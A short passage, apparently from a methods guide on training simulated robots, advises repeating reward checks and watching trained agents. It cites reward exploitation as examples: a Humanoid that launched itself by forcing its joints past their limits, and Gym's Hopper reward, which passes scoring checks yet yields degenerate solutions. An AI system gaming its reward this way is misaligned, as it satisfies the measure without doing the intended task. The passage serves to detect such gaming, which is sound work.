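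The author should repeat the checks after changing the body, the simulator or the time step, and repeat the training when switching algorithms. The first four checks cover only behaviour that someone anticipated. Watching the trained robots can reveal other behaviour, such as that of the Humanoid in Pagliuca and colleagues' experiments, which launched itself by forcing its joints past their limits.

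A reward can pass the scoring checks and still produce degenerate solutions, as Gym's Hopper reward does.
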